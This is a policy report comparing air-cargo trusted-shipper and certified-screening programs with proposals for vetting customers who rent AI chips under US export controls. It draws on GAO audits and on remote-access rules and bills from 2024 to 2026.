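# Trusted-shipper and trusted-trader programs as models for pre-verified compute customers

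## Trusted status and the problem of knowing compute customers

In a trusted-status program, an authority vets a company or person once and then gives them lighter or faster treatment for as long as they keep the status. Governments have run such programs for decades, mostly in transport and trade. US rules keep freight off passenger aircraft unless it comes from a known shipper, a firm whose legitimacy someone has already established. Customs services inspect fewer containers from importers they have certified, and travelers who have passed a background check stand in a shorter security line. The reasoning is much the same in each case. Inspectors have limited time and most traffic is harmless, so vetting regular users carefully in advance leaves more time to check unfamiliar ones.

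The same idea has now come up for computing power. A compute provider rents out computing power, chiefly AI chips in data centers, over a network. Its customers never touch the hardware and may be on another continent. Suppose a firm that registered in Singapore last year asks for 2,000 chips for four months. The provider can look the firm up in the company register, check its name against sanctions lists and ask what the chips are for. It has no easy way to learn who funds the firm, whether the stated purpose is true, or whether the firm will pass its access on to somebody else. A government might know some of this from intelligence or old license applications, but compute providers mostly do not.

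If the provider turns the firm away, the firm can go to a competitor, which has to vet it from scratch. An honest customer also repeats work, since it gives the same ownership papers to every provider it uses.

Governments care because foreign companies could use rented chips to train AI models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns in its latest rule on the subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and those companies have turned to renting them abroad. If reports are right that they could rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips, that would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent, according to *Remote Access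 Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

### Checking customers, and relying on someone else's checks

A provider runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. The term comes from banking, where the law requires banks to identify account holders to guard against money laundering. A bank or cloud company that does its own checks controls their quality, but it also pays for them and bears the consequences of anything they miss.

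The alternative is reliance, in which a provider, carrier or foreign agency acts on a status that someone else has granted and does not repeat the vetting. Banking also has a limited form of this. A US bank may rely on another regulated institution's identification of a shared customer if the reliance is reasonable and the other institution certifies every year, under contract, that it has its own anti-money-laundering program. Those conditions matter because reliance shifts risk as well as work, and someone has to be responsible if the first check was wrong.

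The proposed remedy for compute is a government-backed list of vetted customers. A company would apply once, declare its owners and intended uses, and submit to checks that draw on records that providers cannot see. If it passed, it would become a pre-verified compute customer, and any participating provider could look it up and open a large account without repeating the inquiry. In return, the customer would get quicker access or larger allocations. Customers off the list could still rent, presumably after slower and closer checks, unless the government made the list compulsory. Academic proposals for KYC rules on compute go back to 2023.

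### Six tasks

Any trusted-status program, whatever it certifies, has to get six things done, and the same body need not do them all.

1. Set the standard, meaning decide what an applicant must show. US Customs and Border Protection, a state agency, writes the security criteria for CTPAT, its voluntary program for importers, carriers and other traders.
2. Vet the applicant before granting the status. In US air cargo this falls largely to industry: the airline or the freight forwarder establishes that a shipper is legitimate, under rules from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).
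3. Keep the list, so that others can tell who holds the status today. The European Commission runs a database of approved air-freight handlers and shippers, and companies in the chain consult it before they accept cargo as secure.
4. Rely on it. An airline that takes a sealed pallet from a private screening site certified by the TSA loads it without screening it a second time.
5. Re-check members later, usually on site, to see whether their practice still matches what they declared. European authorities may leave this to a third party, an independent validator whom they have approved, who visits the shipper's premises.
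6. Remove members that no longer deserve the status. Customs and Border Protection can suspend a CTPAT company or expel it.

Organizations can also share a single task. For TSA PreCheck, the US program for air travelers, private companies collect applicants' documents and fingerprints, while the TSA runs the background checks and decides whom to approve. A government may instead handle every task except relying on the status, as the United States does with Validated End-Users, foreign facilities that may receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment.

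Ordinary KYC fits the same scheme. A cloud company that works alone decides what it wants to know, checks the customer, keeps its own file, acts on the file, reviews the customer again when something seems odd, and closes the account if it must. Nobody else learns the result. A government-backed program would take over some of these tasks and leave the rest to the company, and the division matters a good deal. The later reviews may be hard to move, because a provider that relies on a list of pre-verified customers still has the best view of what they do after the account opens.

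### Whether renting a chip is exporting it

US law deals with cloud customers mainly through export controls, and for most of the cloud industry's history those controls did not cover renting. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items (goods, software and technology). A customer who rents time on a chip receives none of these, as BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's alert, quotes the core of the guidance: "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

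Data-center operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built a business on that reading, lawfully buying advanced chips and renting them to customers in China who could not have bought them. As late as July 2026, the law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), described such rentals as generally permitted, with some exceptions. Remote access to controlled technology, rather than just computing time, could count as an export, and US persons needed licenses to support certain activities.

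The first attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It covered US providers of infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent raw machines and run their own software on them. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, determine whether a foreign person was behind each account, and certify their identification programs to Commerce each year. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. Commerce relied on emergency economic powers, so it did not need to argue that renting was an export. Providers with an approved program for deterring abuse could be exempted from the identification requirement, which is a kind of trusted status for the provider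 rather than its customers.

Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training, but not the January 2021 order behind the identification requirement. There is no sign of a final rule or formal withdrawal since then.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, license that access and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warned of considerable disruption, because cloud companies had built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power was not an export.

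The bill leaves BIS to decide which items, countries and customers to cover, and would restrict no one by itself. The two chambers differ on how far that power should reach. The House text defines remote access broadly, as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025, covers only infrastructure as a service, and only customers tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS recommended adding managed platforms, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and instructions, because a company could otherwise avoid the law by training its model on one. It also noted that the House wording appears to cover finished software services, which could give BIS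 clear authority over access to AI models.

The bill had still not become law in mid-November, but a related measure has moved faster. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defense authorization bill, the last such approval it needed. Senator Dave McCormick, the lead sponsor of S. 3519, backs the act's provisions against Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The article does not name the Remote Access Security Act, so it is unclear how much of that bill's text would survive in the package. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one.

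### The rule of November 2026

BIS put its interim final rule warning of weapons and espionage into effect on 19 November 2026, without waiting for the statute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

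BIS sets the threshold for "large" at a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across the chips in use. Each chip's rating depends on its speed and the length of the numbers it handles. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would cross the threshold, as would five of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks. BIS counts linked data centers as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer between connected sites. The wording does not clearly cover a customer that rents smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

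Under a note on what counts as knowledge, a chip seller must obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks, including whether persons in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. The inquiry also extends beyond the data center's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a license may be required when a customer with no Chinese owner trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

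An operator whose chips arrived lawfully still needs a license if it later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold. Operators that already did so had 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The requirement applies to foreign data centers even if they are American-owned. But BIS's control applies to exports and foreign transfers, and chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents from a data center in Virginia.

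Whether BIS had the power to do all this is in dispute. WilmerHale points out that the agency had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority, and then acted without it. BIS now maintains that it already had part of this authority, because a 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" in a restricted country always covered data centers where such an entity used more than half of the compute. It has invited companies that read the text otherwise to report themselves. The law firms that question these claims advise the companies that have to comply, so they have reason to look for weak points. Still, the older guidance is hard to reconcile with the new position, and no court has yet settled the matter.

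Two members of the House introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

None of these measures would give providers a shared list of vetted customers. The November rule makes customer checks stricter but leaves each data center to do its own. No program for pre-verifying compute customers is known to be operating, though a small or private one could exist without much publicity. The closest official U.S. scheme certified foreign data centers to receive chips, but it did not certify the customers who rented those chips, and BIS abolished it in the November rule.

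## Known shippers and regulated agents in air cargo

Airlines and freight forwarders in the United States have shared a government list of vetted customers since 2004. A freight forwarder, which US rules call an indirect air carrier, collects goods from many shippers, consolidates them and delivers them to airlines. *Aviation Security* (2005), a Government Accountability Office audit, cites a Transportation Security Administration estimate that about 80 percent of shippers used a forwarder. Airlines therefore often carry cargo from companies they have never dealt with.

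Passenger planes carry freight beneath the cabin, where a bomb would threaten everyone on board. In 2004 they carried about a quarter of the 23 billion pounds of cargo flown within the United States. That share has since fallen to 5.5 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Air Cargo Shipments, Operations, and Facilities*, but passenger planes still carry about 38.5 percent of cargo on international routes to and from the United States.

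### How the rule arose

The known shipper program dates from the mid-1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securing Air Cargo*. After two airliners crashed in 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then ran aviation security, set up a working group with the cargo industry, which asked that year for a tighter definition of "known shipper". The FAA did not change the definition until September 1999, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2002). From then on, a shipper needed an established business history with the airline or forwarder.

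Unknown shippers could still send goods on passenger aircraft. The forwarder either screened their cargo or identified it to the airline, which screened it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government barred unknown shippers' cargo from passenger planes.

Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act that November. The act created TSA and required the screening of all cargo on passenger aircraft. TSA's chief counsel interpreted screening to include ways of evaluating property other than inspecting it, and the agency held that identifying cargo as a known shipper's counted. This interpretation had some basis, since the act itself recognized the known-shipper program as a screening mechanism. For several years, verifying the shipper could therefore satisfy the screening requirement, until in 2007 Congress required physical screening of all cargo on passenger planes.

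### How a shipper becomes known

A company that wants known-shipper status applies to an airline or a forwarder, which does the first check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Known shipper program*, a forwarder must "determine the shipper's validity and integrity" as its security program provides, and must keep known shippers' cargo separate from other cargo. A parallel section gives airlines the same duties and also requires them to ensure the cargo is screened or inspected as their programs specify.

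The actual tests are in those security programs, which TSA keeps confidential. The cargo airline Amerijet tells customers on its *Known Shipper* page that TSA publishes no set list of requirements and evaluates each application individually. A shipper can therefore be rejected without knowing exactly what it had to show.

The airline or forwarder then enters the shipper in TSA's Known Shipper Management System. According to TSA's *Air Cargo Security Requirements* (2024), a filing that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, each entry consists of a name, an address and a telephone number. TSA allows two minutes per entry and expects 800,000 electronic entries a year. It also pays $6.5 million a year for outside business vetting, which covers the addresses of companies that ask to ship on passenger aircraft. That is about $8 per entry, which suggests an automated comparison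 with commercial records rather than much of an investigation.

When an airline or forwarder cannot enter a shipper electronically, it visits the shipper and completes a paper form. TSA expects this to happen about 1,400 times a year. The form records the date of the visit, the business's name, address, and employer identification number, and the signatures of the visitor and the shipper.

TSA often already recognizes businesses, and they can qualify for a faster known-shipper application, according to Alaska Air Cargo's *What is a Known Shipper?*. If TSA does not approve a business, the airline can appeal on its behalf, which may take several weeks, according to the airline's *Business Known Shipper Approval Process*. The owner can also apply as an individual, but must then pay for a site visit every year.

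Once a shipper is in the database, other carriers can rely on the entry. A forwarder that has never dealt with the shipper can look up whether it is known. If it is, the system returns a unique identification number, and the forwarder can accept the cargo for a passenger aircraft. The system also checks names against the Treasury Department's list of restricted parties and warns the forwarder of a match. Before the database existed, each carrier kept its own records and had to verify shippers that its competitors had already verified.

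All of this concerns the business, so a carrier that relies on the entry learns that somebody found the shipper legitimate, but not what is in the box, who packed it or who had access to it on the way. GAO noted in 2002 that forwarders and airlines did not have to check and record the identity of a known shipper's employees who delivered cargo. The FAA had paid for a trial at Chicago's O'Hare Airport that used fingerprints and smart cards to match truck drivers to their loads. The trial ended in 1999 with good results, but TSA had no plans to extend the system to other airports.

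### What the audits found

GAO's 2002 audit was mostly a review of other people's findings. Between August and December, its staff read government and industry studies and interviewed officials, airlines, forwarders and security experts, but they did not test the known shipper program themselves.

The studies pointed to weak security procedures at some carriers and forwarders, and to possible tampering wherever cargo changed hands between the shipper and the aircraft. The main evidence that tampering was possible was theft. An industry coalition put cargo theft across all forms of transport at more than $10 billion a year, and the FBI estimated that most US cargo theft happened in terminals, transfer facilities and consolidation areas. Someone who can steal a package from a shipment could presumably also add one, and vetting the shipper does not prevent that.

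TSA had begun a field test of its database in October 2002, and about 250 airlines and forwarders had supplied the names of some 165,000 shippers. Participation was voluntary, and some forwarders were reluctant to join because they feared that putting their customers on a shared list would hurt them competitively. The fear was reasonable, since a forwarder's customer list is a large part of its assets. GAO recommended a comprehensive cargo security plan with priorities, costs and deadlines. TSA officials called the recommendation reasonable and agreed to consider it.

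The 2005 audit went further, with GAO spending about fifteen months interviewing TSA officials and 48 industry stakeholders, visiting 12 airports and analyzing TSA's inspection records. GAO did not choose the airports at random, so its observations there may not apply to other airports. The public version omits sensitive security information, including most details of the problems with the known shipper program.

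The database had grown but was still far from complete:

| | Number using or in the database, May 2005 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Known shippers | about 400,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Airlines, passenger and all-cargo | 89 | 285 |
| Freight forwarders | over 500 | about 3,800 |

Some industry estimates put the number of known shippers as high as 3 million, in which case the database held only about one in seven. An airline or forwarder could still establish a shipper's status outside the database, so the missing shippers may have been vetted. But TSA could not check companies it had no record of, and other carriers could not look them up.

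GAO also concluded that the information in the database might not be reliable. It gave its reasons only in the restricted version of the report, so outside readers cannot tell whether the problem was wrong addresses, defunct companies or something more serious. GAO judged that the eligibility criteria might not by themselves stop terrorists from becoming known shippers. Local TSA officials and groups representing airlines, pilots and law enforcement thought the program might provide some benefit but was not enough alone. TSA answered that the program was one of several layers of security, along with random inspections, checks on crew members and controlled access to aircraft.

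The random inspections also had gaps. Since November 2003 TSA had required airlines to inspect a percentage of their cargo, and in 2005, on instructions from Congress, it tripled the percentage for passenger planes. TSA exempted some cargo because of its nature and size, and said this cargo posed no significant risk. Both the percentage and the list of exempt cargo were secret. GAO staff watched loading and unloading at four airports and found that a considerable amount of the cargo was exempt. Airlines and several local TSA officials thought the exemptions could create a vulnerability. Exempt goods from a known shipper could fly without anyone having looked inside.

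TSA does not directly regulate shippers, so it inspected the airlines and forwarders that vouched for them. From January 2003 to January 2005 it carried out 36,635 cargo inspections and found 4,343 violations, or about 12 for every 100 inspections. Of these, 288 concerned the rules for accepting cargo. The most common problem, with 565 cases, was a forwarder's failure to follow its own security program, which TSA attributed partly to unfamiliarity with the rules. These figures are hard to judge because the agency had never decided what level of compliance was acceptable. The maximum civil penalty was $10,000, or $25,000 for an aircraft operator.

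The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, generally agreed with GAO's six recommendations. TSA had told GAO that it had no plans to revise the exemptions for passenger planes, but the department replied that it was already consulting industry about them while designing a new system for identifying risky cargo. GAO objected that the review should not have to wait for that system. The department also promised a plan to keep the new system's data accurate, with continuous monitoring for significant changes.

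TSA's 2006 rules require carriers and forwarders to use the industry-wide database rather than leaving participation voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Cargo Security*. The cost estimates in TSA's *Air Cargo Security Requirements* (2006) help explain why the agency had relied so heavily on shippers' identity. TSA estimated that the rules would cost about $2 billion over ten years, including $1.49 billion for inspecting cargo on passenger aircraft, even though airlines then had to inspect only a portion of it. By contrast, TSA estimated in 2024 that entering shippers electronically costs the industry less than $1 million a year in labor.

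The audits measured how the program operated but did not test whether it stopped anyone. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of early 2018, nobody had successfully attacked a passenger aircraft with a bomb hidden in air cargo. However, one of two parcel bombs sent from Yemen toward the United States in 2010 traveled on two passenger flights before authorities found it. The known shipper rule may have deterred some attempts, but such plots are so rare that the record would probably look much the same if the rule had done very little.

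### The European chain

The European Union's rules, now mostly in Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, focus instead on whether the cargo has stayed secure since somebody packed it. Cargo meets them if an approved company screens it, or if it comes from an approved shipper and nobody has had a chance to interfere with it since.

A regulated agent, usually a freight forwarder or handling company, screens cargo and protects it on its way to the aircraft. The national aviation authority approves each of the agent's sites after examining its security program and checking the premises.

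A known consignor is a business that ships its own goods and has secured them at the source. Before approving a site, the authority, or an independent validator acting for it, inspects the site using a published checklist. The checklist covers how the company recruits and trains staff, who can enter the packing and storage areas, and how the goods leave the building. The company has to protect the goods from the point at which they are identifiable as air cargo. The approval applies to the site, and the authority must repeat the check at least every five years. Cargo from a known consignor may fly on passenger aircraft without further screening, as long as it stays protected on the way.

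Until new rules took effect in 2010, forwarders in some EU member states could recognize known consignors themselves, much as American forwarders vouch for known shippers. Authorities then took over approval, and companies that already had the status were given a transition period of about three years.

In the United States, the 1996 working group suggested studying outside inspections for freight forwarders. The FAA asked for money to carry it out in 1999, but Congress did not provide any.

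Europe kept one category, the account consignor, that relied largely on trust. An account consignor's goods could travel without screening, but only on all-cargo aircraft. A regulated agent designated the shipper without a visit from the authority. The agent recorded the shipper's company details and obtained a signed declaration in which the shipper promised to prepare its goods on secure premises, use reliable staff and protect the goods from interference. The shipper was in effect certifying itself, and the agent had a commercial interest in accepting its word.

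The justification was that cargo planes carry no passengers and were therefore less attractive targets. The parcel bombs of 2010 weakened that argument, partly because shipments can move between passenger and cargo aircraft during a single journey. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, later withdrew the easier treatment of all-cargo flights. From mid-2021, its standards required cargo on international commercial flights, whether passenger or all-cargo, to be screened or to come through an approved secure chain. Account consignors did not meet that requirement because no authority had examined them. The EU stopped designating new ones in June 2017 and abolished the category at the end of June 2021. Companies that had relied on it had to be approved as known consignors or have a regulated agent screen their goods.

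### One pallet, two chains

Suppose a factory sends a pallet of pump parts by truck to a forwarder, which delivers it to an airline for a passenger flight. The American column shows the known shipper rule as it worked around 2005, before Congress required physical screening. In the European column, the factory is a known consignor.

| Stage | United States, around 2005 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
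| The factory packs the pallet | Nobody vouches for the packing. An airline or forwarder has already vouched that the factory is a legitimate business. | The factory vouches for the packing, under procedures that the authority has checked on site. |
| A truck takes it to the forwarder | The known shipper rule makes nobody vouch for the driver or the journey. | The haulier has promised in writing to keep the load secure. The forwarder checks the driver's identity and looks for tampering. |
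| The forwarder prepares it for the flight | The forwarder confirms that the factory is a known shipper and keeps the pallet apart from unknown cargo. | The forwarder, as a regulated agent, confirms the factory's status in the EU database, protects the pallet and declares it secure. |
| The airline accepts it | The airline relies on the factory's status. It may pick the pallet for random inspection unless the cargo is exempt. | The airline checks the forwarder's status, the security declaration and the state of the pallet, then loads it without screening. |

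If the European forwarder finds a torn wrapper, or the haulier never gave its promise, the pallet loses its secure status and a regulated agent has to screen it, though the factory may still be a known consignor. In the American system, the status belonged to the company, and the database held no information about individual pallets.

### Vouching for an identity and certifying a process

The two systems give a carrier different assurances. An American forwarder that enters a shipper in the database vouches for the shipper's identity, meaning that the business exists, is where it claims to be and appears honest. A European authority that approves a known consignor certifies the site's process for keeping goods under control from packing until they leave.

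An identity check is cheap enough to cover more than a million companies, most of which ship nothing dangerous and would never agree to an inspection just to send an occasional parcel. The result is also quick to share, because every carrier interprets a name and address the same way. But the check can't prevent an honest company from unknowingly shipping a dangerous box if an employee or driver has tampered with the contents. A patient attacker could also set up a real business and build an ordinary shipping history before sending something dangerous.

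Certifying a process deals with some of this, since it controls who can reach the goods. It costs more per company, and smaller shippers may find it easier to pay for screening. It also relies on the site still working as it did when it was inspected, which can be up to five years earlier. People must still be trusted, because an insider who has passed the background check may know the procedures well enough to get around them.

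The American system mixes the two approaches. TSA regulates how airlines and forwarders handle cargo, and it runs threat assessments on their workers. The American and European systems differ mainly in where the controls start. In Europe they start where a known consignor packs the goods, while under the known shipper rule they started when the forwarder or airline took over the cargo.

A government that wanted to pre-verify compute customers would likewise have to check who they are, certify how they operate, or do both. Checking ownership and business records, which resembles the known shipper rule, would help a provider avoid renting to a front company but would reveal little about what a genuine company does with the chips. To certify a customer's process, the government would have to examine how the customer controls its accounts, who can start a training run, and whether the customer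 passes access on to others.

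## Certified screening and the 100 percent air-cargo mandate

In August 2007, Congress decided that knowing the shipper was no longer enough to put cargo on a passenger plane. The Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act required the Department of Homeland Security to have half of this cargo screened by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010. The act also required a level of security "commensurate" with that for checked baggage. Checked bags were screened more closely than cargo at the time, because federal law already required explosives detection machines for every bag.

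Critics had complained about the known shipper rule for years. The Congressional Research Service reported in February 2008 that a company could obtain known shipper status fairly easily, and that an impostor could forge the shipping papers that identified cargo as coming from a known shipper. Some members of Congress also distrusted TSA's policy of inspecting only selected shipments, and Congress had used several spending bills to push the agency to inspect more. In the House debate, Representative Hastings of Florida said Congress had never gone further to protect the flying public (Congressional Record, 2007). The cargo industry generally opposed the 100 percent screening requirement as burdensome and costly. Both the industry and TSA had argued for concentrating on risky shipments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Screening and Securing Air Cargo*.

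The act's definition of screening, now in the U.S. Code's *Screening passengers and property* (2017), covers X-rays, explosives detection machines, chemical trace tests, trained dogs, and hand searches combined with a check of the manifest. Confirming the shipper's identity, even by finding the shipper in the known shipper database, does not count as screening on its own. But TSA may approve other methods, including "a program to certify the security methods used by shippers", and it built its new program on that clause.

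### Why TSA moved screening away from the airport

Much air freight reaches the airport already packed on large pallets or in metal containers shaped to fit the aircraft, so screening the individual boxes requires taking the load apart and rebuilding it. In 2002, TSA estimated from computer models that airports could process only 4 percent of their daily freight if they physically screened all of it.

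TSA considered making the airlines do all the screening or running its own screening centers at airports, but rejected both options because airports had too little room. Passenger planes carried 7.6 million pounds of cargo a day, and 18 airports handled 65 percent of the domestic portion, according to TSA's *Air Cargo Screening* (2011), the program's final rule. Several commenters wanted federal employees to do the screening. TSA replied that Congress had told it to establish a screening system, which did not require it to screen the cargo itself.

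The alternative was to screen goods before anyone consolidated them. A factory that packs pump parts has each carton open anyway, so an employee can search it before closing it, and the factory doesn't need to buy an X-ray machine. A forwarder can screen boxes before stacking them on a pallet. If the cargo then stays secure, the airline can load it on arrival.

TSA's Certified Cargo Screening Program began at 18 busy airports and expanded to all US airports in early 2009. Joining was voluntary, but a certified facility had to follow TSA's rules and accept its inspections. Airlines remained responsible for ensuring that all domestic cargo on their passenger planes had been screened, even when someone else did the screening.

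### How a facility becomes certified

1. The facility applies. Manufacturers, warehouses, forwarders and other sites may do so if they hand cargo directly to an airline or a forwarder, according to TSA's *Cargo Programs*. The forms TSA listed in 2024 include a letter of intent, a profile of the facility, a security profile and an attestation from a principal of the company. A known shipper's database entry is far shorter.
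2. It adopts a security program that TSA has approved. The program covers access to the building, the handling of cargo, staff training and computer security. The facility also names security coordinators whom TSA can reach at any hour.
3. TSA checks the staff. Everyone who screens cargo, or can reach screened cargo unescorted, must pass a security threat assessment, as must the facility's senior manager. TSA compares their names with watch lists and other databases, keeps repeating the comparison, and requires a new application every five years. One commenter objected that workers with access to passengers' baggage also had to pass a fingerprint-based criminal records check. TSA agreed that fingerprints gave more security but left the matter to a later rule.
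4. TSA visits the site, examines its procedures and training, and points out anything the applicant must fix before approval. One commenter wanted TSA to certify whole companies after inspecting a sample of their facilities. TSA refused because each building has its own layout and security arrangements. A certificate lasts 36 months, after which TSA examines the facility again.
5. The facility screens the cargo piece by piece, using an approved method. It keeps a log of how each shipment was screened and by whom, and reports the number and weight of screened shipments to TSA every month.
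6. It secures the cargo for the journey. Staff apply tamper-evident tape, and the truck has to meet security requirements of its own. These custody measures continue until the cargo is on the plane.

The last step drew the sharpest objection, from a commenter who argued that tamper-evident tape is cheap enough for a terrorist to buy or copy and that an intruder would have time to tamper with cargo in storage. TSA answered that it relied on several layers of protection and that air cargo rarely sits for long. GAO noted in a June 2010 audit that TSA told facilities when and how to use tamper-evident products but set no standard for the products. In 2009, the DHS inspector general had found people handling or transporting air cargo without the required background checks.

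### The June 2010 audit

GAO spent almost two years on the audit and published it about five weeks before the final deadline. Its staff analyzed TSA's screening data and visited five airports, where they interviewed 7 airlines, 24 forwarders and 3 shippers, among others. GAO warned that it could not generalize from the interviews, which included few shippers even though shippers turned out to be the weak point.

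TSA thought the system would work best if airlines, forwarders and shippers each screened about a third of domestic cargo, though it described this as an illustration rather than a precise target. In the shippers' share, it included independent companies that screen other firms' cargo for a fee.

| Share of domestic passenger cargo screened, by weight | February 2009 | March 2010 | TSA's ideal for August 2010 |
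|---|---|---|---|
| Shippers and independent screening companies | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Freight forwarders | 19% | 32% | 33% |
| Airlines, with TSA dogs and staff | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Total, before rounding | 59% | 68% | 100% |

The industry had passed the 50 percent mark on time. TSA had first required airlines to screen all non-exempt cargo on narrow-body planes, which carried only about a quarter of domestic passenger cargo. But according to TSA (2008), meeting the 50 percent goal would mean full screening on flights that together carried more than three-quarters of all passengers. The cargo left for last was the hardest to screen. No TSA-approved machine could screen a loaded pallet or container, and in May 2010 TSA stopped accepting dogs as the main method of screening them.

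The total had risen by less than one percentage point a month, so GAO questioned whether the industry could reach 100 percent by August without disrupting commerce. TSA said it had surveyed current and prospective members and expected only short delays at the 18 major airports, but it could not show GAO any documentation of the survey's methods or results.

GAO also doubted the figures, although it accepted them as a general indication. The companies reported their own screening, and TSA checked for missing or duplicate entries but could not otherwise verify the data. Inspectors read the screening logs when they visited a facility but did not compare them with the monthly reports. Senior officials said comparing them would burden the industry too much, but agreed that some kind of random check was important.

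TSA was also behind on inspections. Between a quarter and a third of certified facilities had never had a comprehensive inspection, and TSA would have to at least double its pace to carry out the two a year it had planned for each facility. On its visits, GAO found one forwarder that believed it could screen cargo on some days and skip others, which the rules did not allow. Another had put together its training materials from information it found on the internet.

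Many companies screened cargo with explosives trace detection, in which a worker takes a sample from the outside of a package and a machine tests it for residue. A pilot study by the department's science directorate found in July 2009 that this method was poor at detecting explosives inside cargo. If so, the percentage of cargo screened was a poor measure of security. TSA disputed the finding and cited other studies, which reached GAO too late for it to review. Companies were using these machines while TSA was still testing them for cargo, and they hesitated to buy more because TSA could later remove a model from its list.

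### Who joined, and who waited

By 1 March 2010 the program had 583 members. TSA's 2009 rule had forecast about 5,600, although officials later questioned that number.

Companies whose goods could be harmed if outsiders opened them had the clearest reason to join. TSA recruited mainly drug and chemical makers, producers of perishable food, and funeral homes. Large forwarders could also justify buying screening machines, and TSA reimbursed some forwarders up to $375,000 in the first round. To qualify for reimbursement, a site had to handle roughly 500,000 pounds of consolidated cargo a year, which excluded most certified facilities.

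Small forwarders made up 80 percent of forwarding companies but handled only 20 percent of the cargo. TSA and the forwarders' association agreed that most small forwarders would find the equipment, staff and building work for screening too expensive. TSA suggested that they send their cargo to independent screening companies, but those companies were struggling to find customers.

Most other shippers had little reason to join quickly. Before August 2010, an airline could meet its required percentage by screening loose boxes and leaving the difficult pallets unscreened. Business was poor after the financial crisis, and most airlines screened cargo for free to keep their customers. A shipper that stayed out therefore paid nothing and suffered few delays, while one that joined had to train staff, secure its premises and admit inspectors. Compute providers could have the same trouble filling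 a voluntary program if ordinary customers already got quick access after light checks.

GAO urged TSA to prepare a contingency plan, which might have included requiring some companies to join the screening program. TSA declined, and its officials said that any cargo certified facilities and airlines could not screen would not fly on passenger planes. That would satisfy the law, but GAO feared that freight would back up at airports or shift to trucks and cargo planes.

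### After the deadline

TSA concluded that the industry had screened all cargo loaded on passenger planes in the United States by August 2010. The Congressional Research Service later reported that all domestic cargo underwent physical screening. The deadline probably helped, since shippers could no longer count on airlines to leave difficult cargo unscreened. But TSA based its conclusion on industry data, the kind GAO had said nobody verified. TSA had also decided not to require physical screening of cargo transferred from inbound international flights to domestic ones, which the industry estimated was about 30 percent of domestic cargo.

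Some freight may have left passenger planes, as industry analysts predicted when the mandate passed. The Congressional Research Service put passenger planes' share of domestic air freight at about 10 percent in early 2008. But that share had been falling since 2001, so the mandate can't fully explain any later decline.

The most instructive change concerned who assessed applicants. TSA's 2009 interim rule allowed TSA-approved private validation firms to do this in the agency's place. Britain had run a similar arrangement successfully, and TSA expected 15,000 applications, more than it thought its own staff could process quickly. The firms would have had to apply to TSA each year, keep their assessment reports and send validation reports to the agency.

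Some commenters said that government should do the assessments. Several others saw a conflict of interest, because the facility would choose and pay the firm that judged it. TSA rejected the first argument but dropped the firms anyway in August 2011, saying it no longer needed them because it had certified just over 1,000 facilities and could handle new applicants itself. It estimated that the change would save $65.9 million over ten years, including $54 million for the facilities. TSA did not claim that the private firms had been too lenient, so the episode is evidence about workload rather than about whether paid validators can be trusted.

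Congress later required TSA to create a program for privately run dog teams that screen cargo, and TSA placed it within the certified screening program. TSA still decides which facilities to certify.

The program has probably become more useful to companies that ship on cargo planes too, because certification looks like one way for an American exporter to meet the 2021 international standards for those flights. A separate arrangement called the ITS amendment let some shipments travel outside the program until 31 October 2023. Since then, according to TSA, those shipments have had to go through the program or be screened by the airline.

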